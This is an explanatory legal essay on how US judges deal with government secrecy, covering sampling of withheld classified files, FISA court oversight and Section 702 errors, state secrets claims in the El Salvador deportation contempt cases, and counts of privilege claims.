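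Bates let the defence file a private brief describing its theory of the case, so that he could read the withheld papers with that theory in mind. Other judges had done this before him, and the government did not object. Some judges have met the defence lawyers alone for the same purpose, and Cannon, after hearing the employees' theories privately, held a session with cleared lawyers from both sides. These steps help, especially when the defence is simple. But the lawyer writing the brief has to guess which details matter, and a defence often changes when a witness says something unexpected. No special advocate contests the secret material on the defendant's behalf, as one might in Britain.

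A security clearance does not guarantee a defense lawyer access to classified information on appeal either. The *Hossain Cert Petition* (2025), from a New York prosecution, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a defendant's constitutional rights are violated when his cleared lawyers cannot see classified information that bears directly on his appeal.

Courts also disagree about who must vouch for the secret. The federal appeals courts in New York and California require the department head to make a formal claim under section 4, as in *Reynolds*. Those in Richmond and New Orleans do not, and Bates sided with them. He relied on detailed declarations from officials who knew the material, and thought a formal claim would add nothing in so clear a case. Poteat (2014), in *Discovering the Artichoke*, traced the split to confusion between the state secrets privilege and the 1980 Act. On her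 account, the privilege was meant to block access to secrets, and Congress wrote the Act to allow access while protecting intelligence sources.

Her reading fits sections 5 and 6 well, since there the government gives up something whenever it refuses to disclose evidence, but it is harder to reconcile with how section 4 works in practice. A department head's signature would not solve the problem, because he may know why a document is dangerous but knows no more about the defence than the judge does.

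### Reading a sample of 1.6 million items

The problem grows with the size of the file. In March 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Asif Merchant, a Pakistani national, of murder for hire and attempted terrorism, according to *Iranian Intelligence Agent Convicted of Terrorism and Murder for Hire*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors said Iran's Revolutionary Guard had sent him to arrange the killing of an American politician. Merchant approached an acquaintance in New York, who went to the authorities and became an informant. Merchant then paid $5,000 to two undercover officers posing as hitmen.

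Press accounts say that the judge, Eric Komitee, let prosecutors withhold about 1.6 million items from the defence after he read samples of them. The prosecutors' announcement of the verdict does not mention the withheld material, and the number has been reported but not established.

Some of what the jury heard shows why a withheld file could matter. Associated Press' *A trial seeks to tie Iranian paramilitary to alleged assassination plot* (2026) described an FBI agent's testimony that Merchant had told her about a Revolutionary Guard handler. The agents had not recorded the interview, the court had sealed their report of it, and the defence questioned its accuracy. Merchant's lawyers described his trips to Iran as pilgrimages and family visits. Intelligence about those trips could have supported either side. Merchant admitted on the witness stand that the Guard had sent him, and the undercover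 meetings were on tape, so it is hard to imagine a withheld document changing the verdict. But a judge ruling on such a document before trial would not have had Merchant's testimony.

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge reads 300 items drawn at random from 1.6 million and finds nothing that would help the defence. The sample size does not come from Merchant's case. If 1% of the whole file were helpful, the chance of 300 misses in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. She can therefore say, with the 95% confidence that statisticians conventionally use, that no more than about 1% of the file is helpful. But 1% of 1.6 million is 16,000 items, and she cannot tell from the sample whether the file contains no helpful items or several thousand.

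Even that result depends on two assumptions. First, the sample must be random, which it isn't if prosecutors pick the items or the judge reads only the top of each folder. Second, the reader must recognise helpful items when she sees them. If she would spot only half of them because she does not know about the uncle in Lahore, finding none in the sample would be consistent with up to about 2% of all the items, or 32,000, being helpful.

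Random sampling works even less well for finding rare items. If only one document in 1.6 million clears the defendant, a sample of 300 has about one chance in 5,300 of including it. If there were ten such documents, the judge would have to read more than 400,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A judge can use random sampling to learn that a file is mostly irrelevant, which may be all she needs to know if prosecutors have collected an agency's entire holdings on Iran, but it is a poor way to find the one document that *Brady* entitles the defendant to have.

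A judge could do better by combining a targeted search with sampling. She could ask the defence for a private list of names, dates, places and phone numbers, have court staff with security clearances search the whole file for them, read every match, and then sample the rest. The search would still cover only what prosecutors had collected.

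## Courts that hear only the government: foreign intelligence surveillance

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court routinely read secret files without an opposing lawyer present, which judges in other American courts do only as an exception. Congress created the court through FISA in 1978, after investigators found that agencies had wiretapped Americans for political reasons. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal trial courts, and they take turns sitting in Washington. Almost everything they read comes from the Justice Department.

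### What an application contains

To wiretap one person in the United States, an FBI agent swears to a written application and the Attorney General or a senior deputy approves it. The application identifies the target and gives facts showing probable cause to believe that he is an agent of a foreign power, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group, and that he uses the phone or account to be tapped. It explains how the government will limit what it keeps about other people. A senior official certifies that a significant purpose of the wiretap is to obtain foreign intelligence and that ordinary methods could not obtain it. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government must apply again to continue the wiretap.

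The target of surveillance cannot attend the hearing, because he would learn of the wiretap and stop using the phone. Judges also issue ordinary search warrants without hearing from the suspect, but he usually learns of the search later, and if prosecutors charge him, his lawyer can challenge the sworn statement behind the warrant. Few targets of foreign intelligence surveillance learn of the court's orders. Even when prosecutors charge one, the trial judge normally reviews the surveillance application without showing it to the defence. In 2014 a judge in Chicago ordered prosecutors to show an application to defence lawyers with security clearances, but the appeals court reversed her within months. An agent who omits an unfavourable fact from an application therefore has little reason to fear that an opposing lawyer will find it.

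The court's staff lawyers do question drafts. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators in 2013 that about 24% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially before a decision. But the staff can only ask about what they have read, so for accuracy the court relies on two other safeguards. The FBI's "Woods procedures" require the agent to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement, and a court rule requires the government to report any material misstatement or omission once it discovers one.

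### Approving a programme for a year

Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence may jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year (statute quoted in Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, 2026). A judge approves the written rules for choosing targets and for keeping and searching the data, but analysts choose the targets without a judge's approval.

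Because foreigners write to Americans, the agencies also collect Americans' messages, and staff may search the stored data for a particular American. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the conditions. Staff need a specific factual basis to expect that the search will return foreign intelligence. Before searching, FBI staff must write down that basis and, except in emergencies, get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The agency must record every American's name or address used as a search term, and the Justice Department then audits these searches.

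The judge in a wiretap case decides whether the facts about one person justify the wiretap. The judge reviewing the programme instead assesses whether the agencies will follow their rules, and she depends on compliance reports from the Justice Department's National Security Division to do so.

### What outside advisers can do

In 2015 Congress required the court to name at least five outsiders eligible to serve as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, amici must now take part in every annual Section 702 review.

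Amici have won real changes. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was breaking the law by not recording which of its searches concerned Americans. The judge agreed, an appeals panel upheld the ruling in 2019, and the bureau had to start keeping those records. Later an amicus warned that using the data to vet foreign travellers could expose the identities of Americans the travellers knew. The court imposed limits, which *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a defence of the programme on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called possible overkill.

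Both arguments were about law and about risks visible in the government's own papers. An amicus has no power to interview agents or search the FBI's systems, and she does not represent a particular target who could tell her that a fact is false.

### Phone records and internet cables

From May 2006 the court let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who called whom and when. Analysts could search the records only using a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. But the agency was also comparing each day's new records with an "alert list", and it reported to the court that every number on the list had met that standard. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers realised during a briefing at the agency that this was wrong, and told the court within a week. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard.

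The agency said its staff had thought the condition applied only to the archive, and that no one understood the whole system. Walton, the judge in the case, wrote in March 2009 that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". Until September, he made the government ask permission for each number it wanted to search.

In May 2011 the government corrected its account of Upstream, the collection from internet cables that Wikimedia later challenged. The equipment could not always separate one email from others travelling with it, so it was also collecting messages between people inside the United States. Judge John Bates asked how many it had collected. Agency staff read a sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13 million items collected in six months, and Bates used the results to estimate that the agency might be acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year.

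That October, Bates wrote that the government had, for the third time in under three years, disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation regarding the scope of a major collection program". He held that the rules for handling this material violated FISA and the Constitution, and approved stricter ones the next month. In both cases the court acted firmly once it knew the truth. The two opinions became public only in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former agency contractor, leaked documents about the programmes.

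### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign whom it suspected of working with Russian intelligence. Judges renewed the order three times, but prosecutors never charged Page.

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported in December 2019 that the four applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals. For example, the CIA had told the FBI that Page was an approved CIA contact for several years and had reported some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers to the agency. The application left this out and presented such dealings as suspicious. When Page's relationship with the CIA came up again in 2017, an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered a CIA email so that it described Page as "not a source". Clinesmith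 later pleaded guilty.

The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's opponents funded. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of the reports. In the later renewal applications, the government told judges that the source seemed truthful and cooperative but did not mention the contradictions.

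Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he considered its explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders were invalid. Horowitz's office read more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, and nobody could do that for every application.

### A wider sample

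Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. His staff selected 29 applications concerning Americans, submitted by eight FBI field offices over five years. They chose by judgement rather than at random, but roughly kept the bureau's mix of terrorism and spying cases. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not produce the Woods file for four of the applications. Each of the other 25 contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, with an average of about 20 and a high of roughly 65.

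Horowitz's staff had arrived at these numbers only by comparing each statement with the file. A true statement counted against the FBI if its supporting document was missing, and the staff had not yet asked whether any error would have affected a judge's decision. The Justice Department reviewed the applications and told the court in summer 2020 that it had found two material errors, neither of which undermined an order. By Horowitz's fuller audit in September 2021, the official count had reached 209 errors, four of them material. He also reported that Woods files were missing or incomplete for roughly 180 of more than 7,000 applications.

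The reassessment makes it unlikely that the FBI routinely invented facts to get wiretaps. It is weaker evidence about omissions, because a Woods check compares each statement in an application with the file meant to support it. The agents on the Page case did the most damage by leaving things out, and an application that omitted the CIA's message could pass the check without error. The department that had submitted the applications also decided which errors were material.

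### A promise to the Supreme Court

Government lawyers also gave the Supreme Court a wrong account of Section 702. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, human rights groups, lawyers and journalists challenged the law, saying they probably talked to people targeted under it. The government replied that they could not prove this. The challengers warned that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever challenge the law. In October 2012, Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, arguing for the government, assured the justices that prosecutors must notify a defendant before using evidence obtained or derived from Section 702 surveillance, and that the defendant could then contest the surveillance. The Court dismissed the case 5–4 in February 2013, and Justice Alito's majority opinion relied on that assurance.

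By then, prosecutors had not notified any defendants of Section 702 surveillance. When the FBI used Section 702 intercepts to get an individual wiretap order, the National Security Division told the defendant only about that order. Verrilli apparently did not know this, although the division's lawyers had reviewed his brief.

The practice came to light because Senator Dianne Feinstein mentioned particular criminal cases when she praised the law in a December 2012 speech. Defence lawyers in two of those cases asked whether the government had used Section 702, and prosecutors would not say. After the *New York Times* reported the mismatch, Verrilli challenged the division's practice and the department abandoned it. In October 2013 Jamshid Muhtorov, a defendant in Colorado, received the first notice.

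The ruling in *Clapper* still stands, but notice allowed defendants to challenge the surveillance. Agron Hasbajrami had already pleaded guilty in New York when prosecutors notified him of the surveillance in 2014. He challenged it, and in a decision made public in January 2025, a trial judge held that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching the stored data for his communications without a warrant. She did not suppress the evidence.

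### The search filters

FBI software included a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let users pick one person and read their messages. The bureau treated this as sorting results it already had. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a critical briefing, Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024. The court ordered the government to investigate, and in February 2025 the department reported that picking a person had run a new search of the raw data. The FBI switched the filter off. The department lacked the historical data to determine whether those searches had followed the rules.

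On March 17, 2026, the court ruled on similar tools in an opinion that is still secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the judge renewed the programme for a year but objected to filters that the FBI, the National Security Agency and others used. The *New York Times* had reported that the agencies must rebuild the filters, because narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to searching for that American.

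The government did not consider filtering a search, so the agencies did not record it as one, according to a source in *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, a *Washington Post* article carried by the Daily Herald. This view has some basis, since the analyst has already run a permitted search and may read what it returned. But Congress required written reasons because singling out an American is the intrusive step, and filtering does that. The Justice Department is appealing, CyberScoop reported.

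Eight days after the ruling, the government published *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that put the FBI's compliance rate on searches for Americans at 98.9%. The Justice Department can audit only recorded searches, so the rate doesn't cover unrecorded ones. Critics told the *Post* that the FBI's official total of 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025 might also be too low.

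Federal law gave the government 180 days, until September 13, to publish the March opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. It had released the previous year's opinion after 178 days. Leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee from both parties had asked for the March opinion by mid-May, to inform the debate on renewing Section 702. In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told senators that he expected to meet the deadline. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration on October 26 of hiding the opinion to secure renewal. The agencies did not answer reporters' questions and have given no public reason for the delay. ODNI (2025) said the redactions in the previous opinion protected intelligence sources and methods. That could explain heavy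 redactions in the March opinion, but hardly the lack of even a summary. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24. Section 702 lapsed in June, so collection now continues under an order that the public cannot read.

### Who found the errors

| What judges believed | Who found the error | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Every number on the phone-records alert list had met the standard | Justice Department lawyers | 2 years 8 months |
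| Upstream did not collect domestic messages on any scale | The government itself | Nearly 3 years from the first Section 702 approval |
| The applications gave a fair account of Carter Page | The inspector general | 3 years 2 months |
| Defendants received notice of Section 702 evidence | Defence lawyers and reporters, then the Solicitor General | About a year after the assurance |
| The FBI recorded its searches for Americans | Justice Department overseers | Unknown |

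No judge or amicus on the surveillance court discovered any of these errors. People with access to agency staff, files or software found all of them except the missing notices, and most of those people worked for the department that had misinformed the court. The duty to correct mistakes does some good, since officials who wanted only to deceive the judges would not have reported themselves.

The table can include only errors that somebody found and the government or a reporter made public. The Page omissions surfaced because the target was politically prominent, and the filter searches left too few records for anyone to reconstruct them. An unknown number of similar mistakes may have affected people whose cases nobody had a reason to investigate.

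## When the government refuses to answer a judge

The surveillance court learned the truth about the phone records and Upstream because government lawyers eventually told it, but the government has refused to answer direct questions from other judges. A judge's options after a refusal depend largely on whether the government has a valid claim of privilege.

### The judge's tools

Judges usually start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if the government keeps refusing.

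| Tool | What it does | Available once the judge accepts a privilege claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller declaration | An official explains more, under penalty of perjury | Only on matters outside the secret |
| Sworn testimony | Officials answer questions from the judge or the other side's lawyers | Only on matters outside the secret |
| Legal fees | The government pays what the other side spent on seeking the evidence | No |
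| Adverse inference | The judge concludes that the missing evidence would have hurt the government | No |
| Facts treated as proved | The government may no longer dispute them | No |
| Civil contempt | The judge imposes a penalty until officials obey, or orders compensation | Not for withholding the privileged evidence |
| Criminal contempt | The court punishes a wilful violation with a fine or prison | Not for withholding the privileged evidence |

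Courts do not penalize the government for withholding privileged evidence because doing so is lawful, which is why the Supreme Court reversed Judge Kirkpatrick's finding of negligence in *Reynolds*. In *Ellsberg*, Judge Edwards quoted McCormick, who wrote that the evidence is unavailable "as though a witness had died".

The privilege against self-incrimination, from which Vinson borrowed his test, gives less protection in civil cases. If a party to a civil fraud suit refuses to testify because his answers might incriminate him, the judge or jury may hold his silence against him, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976).

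A judge can use declarations and testimony to test a privilege claim before she accepts it, as the trial judge did in *Halkin*. If she rejects the claim and orders disclosure, but the government still withholds the evidence, she can use every tool in the table.

Civil contempt often costs the government little. In February 2026 Judge Eric Tostrud of Minnesota found the government in contempt for flying a Mexican man, Fernando Torres, to Texas after an order to keep him in the state. According to Law & Crime's *Judge finds ICE in contempt for violating court order*, Torres's lawyer had paid $568.29 for his flight home, and Tostrud held that the government owed compensation. A judge can also use civil contempt to get information. *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (Boyle, 2026) reported that a Pennsylvania judge had held three senior officials in contempt in October.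 Immigration authorities had rearrested a man a court had freed, then repeatedly failed to answer the judge's questions about it.

Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, found in *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018) that trial judges were willing to hold federal agencies in contempt, but higher courts almost always blocked the punishment.

### The flights to El Salvador

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Lawyers for some of them sued early on Saturday, March 15, in *J.G.G. v. Trump*. At a 5 p.m. hearing, Judge James Boasberg asked the Justice Department's lawyer, Drew Ensign, whether the government planned any such deportations in the next two days. Ensign said he did not know. Boasberg paused the hearing so Ensign could find out, and two planes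 took off during the break, according to Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry*, an article strongly critical of the government.

At about 6:45 Boasberg told Ensign that the people on any plane in the air had to come back to the United States, whether that meant turning the plane around or keeping them on board. His written order at 7:25 began "As discussed in today's hearing" and barred the government from removing them. The planes stopped in Honduras and reached El Salvador just after midnight. Salvadoran officials would not take the women, so the Americans brought them back. The men spent four months in a notorious prison.

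Boasberg then asked when the planes had left and when the men had passed into Salvadoran custody. The government claimed the state secrets privilege. Secretaries Rubio and Noem argued that an answer could complicate diplomatic relations and compromise law enforcement methods, as NPR (2025) reported. Attorney General Bondi wrote that even telling the judge privately would cause significant harm, according to WFIN's *Trump DOJ invokes state secrets in Tren de Aragua deportation case*. The Justice Department also argued that the case concerned the President's constitutional authority.

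The government did agree not to contest, for the purposes of the dispute, that the planes had landed abroad and the men had got off after the written order. It could fairly say that Boasberg needed nothing more to decide whether it had obeyed. But in their reply, the plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU of D.C. (2025) argued that this concession proved a violation, and they pointed to details about the flights that were already public.

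Ashley Deeks, a national security law professor whom NPR interviewed, noticed something unusual about the claim. The government normally uses the privilege to keep evidence from an opposing party, but here it refused a judge who wanted to know whether officials had followed his own order. Negotiations with El Salvador may well have contained real secrets. That is a poor reason for refusing to tell a judge in private when two planes took off, especially when one of the officials claiming the privilege had joked about the flights online. (Rubio had reposted a message that read "Oopsie … Too late" in reply to news of the order.)

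On April 16, still without the missing details, Boasberg found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt. The court described "a willful disregard for its Order" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Officials could either explain how they would purge the contempt or name whoever had decided not to halt the transfer while knowing of his order (Boasberg, 2025, *Order*). They could purge it by giving the men the hearings they had missed.

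### The contempt inquiry

The government appealed instead, and has delayed the inquiry ever since. An appeals panel paused it within days and set aside Boasberg's order in August 2025. In November the full appeals court declined to review that ruling, but six of its eleven judges wrote that Boasberg had done nothing wrong. The government had claimed the privilege over the flights, but three of the six observed in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) that it had never claimed any privilege over the names of the people who made the decision. It appealed when the judge asked who was responsible.

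When Boasberg resumed his inquiry, the government named Noem as the official who had made the decision. In a two-sentence declaration, she said only that she had received legal advice before deciding. Boasberg thought this left him unable to tell whether she had deliberately broken the order, so he called two lawyers, Ensign and Erez Reuveni, to testify. Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer who had become a whistleblower, had emailed the agencies on the evening of the flights asking them to confirm that nobody covered by the order would leave the planes, "to avoid contempt". He also alleged that Emil Bove, then a senior official in the department, had told colleagues the day before the flights that they might have to defy the courts. Bove told senators in 2025 that he had never advised anyone to violate a court order.

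On April 14, 2026, two judges of a three-judge panel ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry. Some of the arguments in their opinion and the government's briefs are serious.

The strongest objection to the contempt inquiry is that a court should not punish someone for violating an order that did not plainly forbid what he did. The written order barred "removing" people, and the government says the men had already left American territory by 7:25. Colorado Politics' *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration* (2026) quotes Judge Neomi Rao's conclusion that the order "did not clearly and specifically bar" handing the men over. Judge Justin Walker accepted that the spoken order had bound the government, but thought the written one replaced it. Boasberg had told the lawyers not to rush to write down his words because a written order would follow.

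Reuveni's emails count heavily against this. So does Ensign's concession in court, six days after the hearing, that he had understood the order to cover handing over the men, according to the ACLU's *Respondents' Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026). Officials who were unsure could have asked Boasberg during the hours the planes sat in Honduras. Judge Michelle Childs, dissenting, pointed out that the written order expressly referred back to the hearing.

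The government also argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job. Under the federal rules, a judge who wants someone tried for contempt committed outside the courtroom must ask the government's lawyers to prosecute, and may appoint another lawyer if they decline. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department argued that Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. The ACLU replied that the panel's ruling on clarity had made any referral pointless. Referring only Noem would also single out the person with the most obvious defence, since she could say she relied on her lawyers. According to Just Security, declarations in the case show that this advice came from Bove and Todd Blanche, who now heads the Justice Department, which would receive the referral.

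The government also said that the legal advice to Noem was privileged. Boasberg had promised to rule on each question about that advice as it came up. The panel thought that testimony about her decision would expose national security deliberations to an open-ended inquiry, but Boasberg could have heard anything sensitive in private. The Supreme Court had set aside his original order because the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, but a party must obey an order until a court lifts it, even if the order later proves wrong.

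On June 22, 2026, the full appeals court set aside the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). It heard three hours of argument on September 29. Judge Patricia Millett asked Shumate whether trial judges may decide if people have committed contempt in front of them, and accused him of wordplay when he answered that they may not "investigate". Shumate said that the department always advises its clients to comply with court orders, and that the government had complied with this one. Rao said she could find no comparable case in which an appeals court had upheld criminal contempt. Lee Gelernt, for the ACLU, answered that no earlier administration had behaved this way. Boston 25 News, which carried the Associated Press report, described the court as often deeply sceptical of the government.

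The court had not announced a decision by early December. In J.G.G., the privilege kept the flight details from Boasberg for a few weeks before he found a way around it, but the appeals have delayed him for more than a year and a half.

### "Take my word for it"

The government also flew Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran who lived in Maryland, to El Salvador on March 15, 2025. An immigration judge had forbidden this in 2019, and the government admitted its mistake. Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to bring him back. On April 10 the Supreme Court agreed that it must "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador, and told it to be ready to share what it could about its efforts.

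The government argued that it had to remove only obstacles on the American side to Abrego Garcia's return. He was in another country's custody, and the government said that judges had no power to direct diplomacy. Xinis could ask what officials had done without rejecting that argument, so she ordered them to produce documents and answer questions. Abrego Garcia's lawyers reported that the government had labelled about 1,140 documents privileged.

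Rubio argued in his declaration supporting the secrecy claim that revealing diplomatic talks would harm foreign relations. The argument is respectable because foreign ministers speak more freely if they expect discretion, and the Supreme Court had accepted a similar one in *Zubaydah*. But Rubio had to connect it to particular documents. At a hearing in May 2025, Xinis complained that he had given her almost no detail to assess and was basically telling her to "take my word for it". The President had also weakened the claim that nobody could safely discuss the matter by agreeing, in a television interview that April, that he could get Abrego Garcia back with a phone call.

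In June 2025 the government returned Abrego Garcia to face charges of smuggling migrants. His return removed the urgent reason for seeing the documents, and Xinis set contempt aside while she dealt with his other claims. On December 3, 2026, with those claims resolved and Abrego Garcia living in Spain, she asked both sides to propose a schedule for arguing about sanctions.

According to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Urges Congress to Intervene After Brutal ICE Arrest and Deportation*, his lawyers want the judge to hold the government in civil contempt. They also want a special master, an outsider whom a judge appoints for a particular task in a case. This person would identify the officials who evaded her discovery orders, and might obtain personal devices from people such as Bondi for her to review. That would be more useful than another declaration because someone independent of the government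 would search for the evidence. But it comes too late to help him get out of prison, which was the original reason for asking.

### How far judges still trust officials

A judge who accepts a short declaration relies on the presumption of regularity, the courts' default assumption that officials act lawfully and state facts truthfully. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court held that only clear evidence can overcome this assumption. The rule is practical because officials make millions of decisions, and courts could not demand proof of good faith behind each one.

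Judicial deference to the executive has limits. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence did not support it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

Since 2025, judges have shown much less trust, and Just Security keeps a running list of cases in which they have questioned the government's candour or refused to apply the presumption. The best evidence comes from immigration cases:

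- In Minnesota, Judge Patrick Schiltz catalogued 209 court orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 142 cases in January and February 2026, according to the ACLU's petition.
- In Texas, Judge Jason Pulliam, a Trump appointee, dealt with a man whom the government had deported to Honduras despite his order. Latchem (2026), in *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over 'Unimaginable' Failures*, reported that he called its explanation "weak and self-serving" and thought that nobody had checked whether the man should be on the plane.
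- In Colorado, government lawyers asked a judge for more time to answer a Guinean woman's petition for release without telling him that she had already left the state. The government deported her to Ghana before the extension ran out, and the local U.S. Attorney's office said it learned of this a day later.

Most of these cases don't involve a deliberate lie. The Colorado lawyers may have known no more than the judge did, like the lawyers who misinformed the Supreme Court about Section 702. An agency that arrests thousands of people quickly will lose track of some of them. But a judge needs to know whether she can rely on a declaration, and carelessness can make it as unreliable as dishonesty can.

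The evidence is weaker for state secrets. A list of cases in which judges criticised the government omits the many cases in which they believed it. In an immigration case, a judge can check whether the government obeyed her by finding out whether the person is in Minnesota or Texas, but she usually has no such check on a claim that disclosing a document would endanger a foreign source. An agency's bad record on detainees is also weak evidence of whether another agency's intelligence officers are telling the truth.

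### When silence counts as evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when a refusal to disclose should make people assume the worst. Suppose several people are selling used cars. Each knows how good her car is and can prove it cheaply, and the buyers know this. If every seller stayed quiet, buyers would offer the price of an average car, so the owner of the best car would show her inspection report to get more. The remaining cars would then be worse on average, so buyers would offer less for them, and the owner of the next best car would gain by showing her report too. This continues until only the worst car is left, so buyers are right to assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

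The argument fails if a seller might have an innocent reason for silence, such as having no report or having to pay a lot to get one. In a state secrets case, the government's innocent reason is that disclosure would harm national security. The more often that reason is true, the less the government's silence counts against it.

Take an invented file of 100 documents, half of them damaging to the government. A share *s* of each half contains real secrets. Assume the worst about the officials, so that they withhold every damaging document as well as every secret one. They withhold all 50 damaging documents, plus 50 × *s* harmless ones. The chance that a withheld document is damaging is

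0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*s*).

If *s* is 0.2, they withhold 60 documents, 50 of them damaging, so the chance that a withheld document is damaging is 83%. If *s* is 0.9, they withhold 95 and the chance is 53%. A judge who knew nothing about the withholding would have put it at 50%, so when most of the file is secret, she learns almost nothing from a refusal, even by the worst officials.

Honest officials would withhold only documents that contain real secrets. At *s* = 0.2, that is 20 documents, ten of them damaging. A withheld document then has a 50% chance of being damaging, the same as any other document, so the judge learns nothing from the refusal. A judge who applies the presumption of regularity assumes that all officials behave this way. If officials also hide a quarter of the 40 damaging documents that contain no secrets, they withhold 30 documents, 20 of them damaging, and the chance rises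 to 67%. A fairly modest amount of cheating therefore makes the refusal informative, provided that real secrets are rare.

This suggests that the details of flights that officials had publicly joked about are a much better subject for an adverse inference than the design of a stealth aircraft. But judges should not necessarily draw one whenever secrets are rare. Even at 83%, a judge would be wrong about one withheld document in six, and the government would have to choose between losing a lawsuit and exposing a real secret. People could also sue over secret subjects expecting the inference to win the case.

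A judge can reduce these risks by asking to read the documents herself. If the government refuses, the need to keep the secret from the public or a foreign enemy does not explain the refusal. The government has to argue that showing the evidence to one federal judge would be dangerous, which is plausible for a living spy's name but much less so for a departure time. In *J.G.G.* the government made that argument about flight details that were partly public. Once a judge has accepted the privilege claim, current law does not let her use such a refusal against the government. But under *Reynolds* she considers all the circumstances when deciding whether to accept the claim, and she could reasonably count a refusal to show her the evidence in private as one of them.

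## How often secrecy claims succeed, and how wrong ones come to light

How much a judge should infer from the government's refusal to disclose evidence depends on how often officials claim secrecy without good reason. Several scholars have counted the government's claims and recorded how judges ruled. Unfounded claims are much harder to count because someone has to examine the withheld evidence afterwards, which has happened in only a handful of cases.

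### Counting the claims

In 2005, the political scientists William Weaver and Robert Pallitto published an early count of reported cases involving the privilege. They found four between *Reynolds* and the 1976 election, and 51 between 1977 and 2001. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *State Secrets Protection Act* (2008), a report supporting a bill to regulate the privilege, cited these figures as evidence of growing use. It also cited Weaver and Pallitto's finding that judges had inspected the disputed documents in fewer than a third of the reported cases.

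Chesney (2007), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Robert M. Chesney in Support of Reversal*, supported the government's position before an appeals court in a suit over AT&T's alleged help with surveillance. Chesney, a law professor, attached a draft article that tabulated every published opinion he could find from 1954 to 2006 in which a court had ruled on a secrecy claim. For the years up to 1976, his table has eleven opinions, while Weaver and Pallitto counted four cases. Two of the eleven come from a single suit, by an inventor whose patents concerned radar evasion, but the gap is still wide. The number of claims evidently depends a good deal on what is counted as a claim.

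Chesney left out freedom-of-information suits, criminal cases under the 1980 Act, and opinions that merely mentioned the privilege. He was more interested in what the government asked for than in how often it asked. The government sought dismissal 27 times between 1971 and 2000 and got it 23 times. From 2001 to 2006 it sought dismissal 15 times and got it 10 times. He concluded that the Bush administration had not departed much from its predecessors. The Senate committee quoted another law professor, Amanda Frost, who thought the government had rarely tried to end whole surveillance suits in the 1970s and 1980s. Chesney's table lists 14 requests for dismissal in those two decades, across all subjects and not just surveillance.

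Donohue (2010), in *The Shadow of State Secrets*, objected that published opinions show how judges rule on the privilege but little about how the government uses it. They omit suits that plaintiffs drop when the government threatens to invoke the privilege, and rulings in which the judge avoids deciding on it. They also omit sealed opinions and unpublished ones, which make up about 80% of the appeals courts' caseload. Donohue found that the government asserted the privilege in more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009. In scores of others, a party raised the privilege because it expected the government to intervene.

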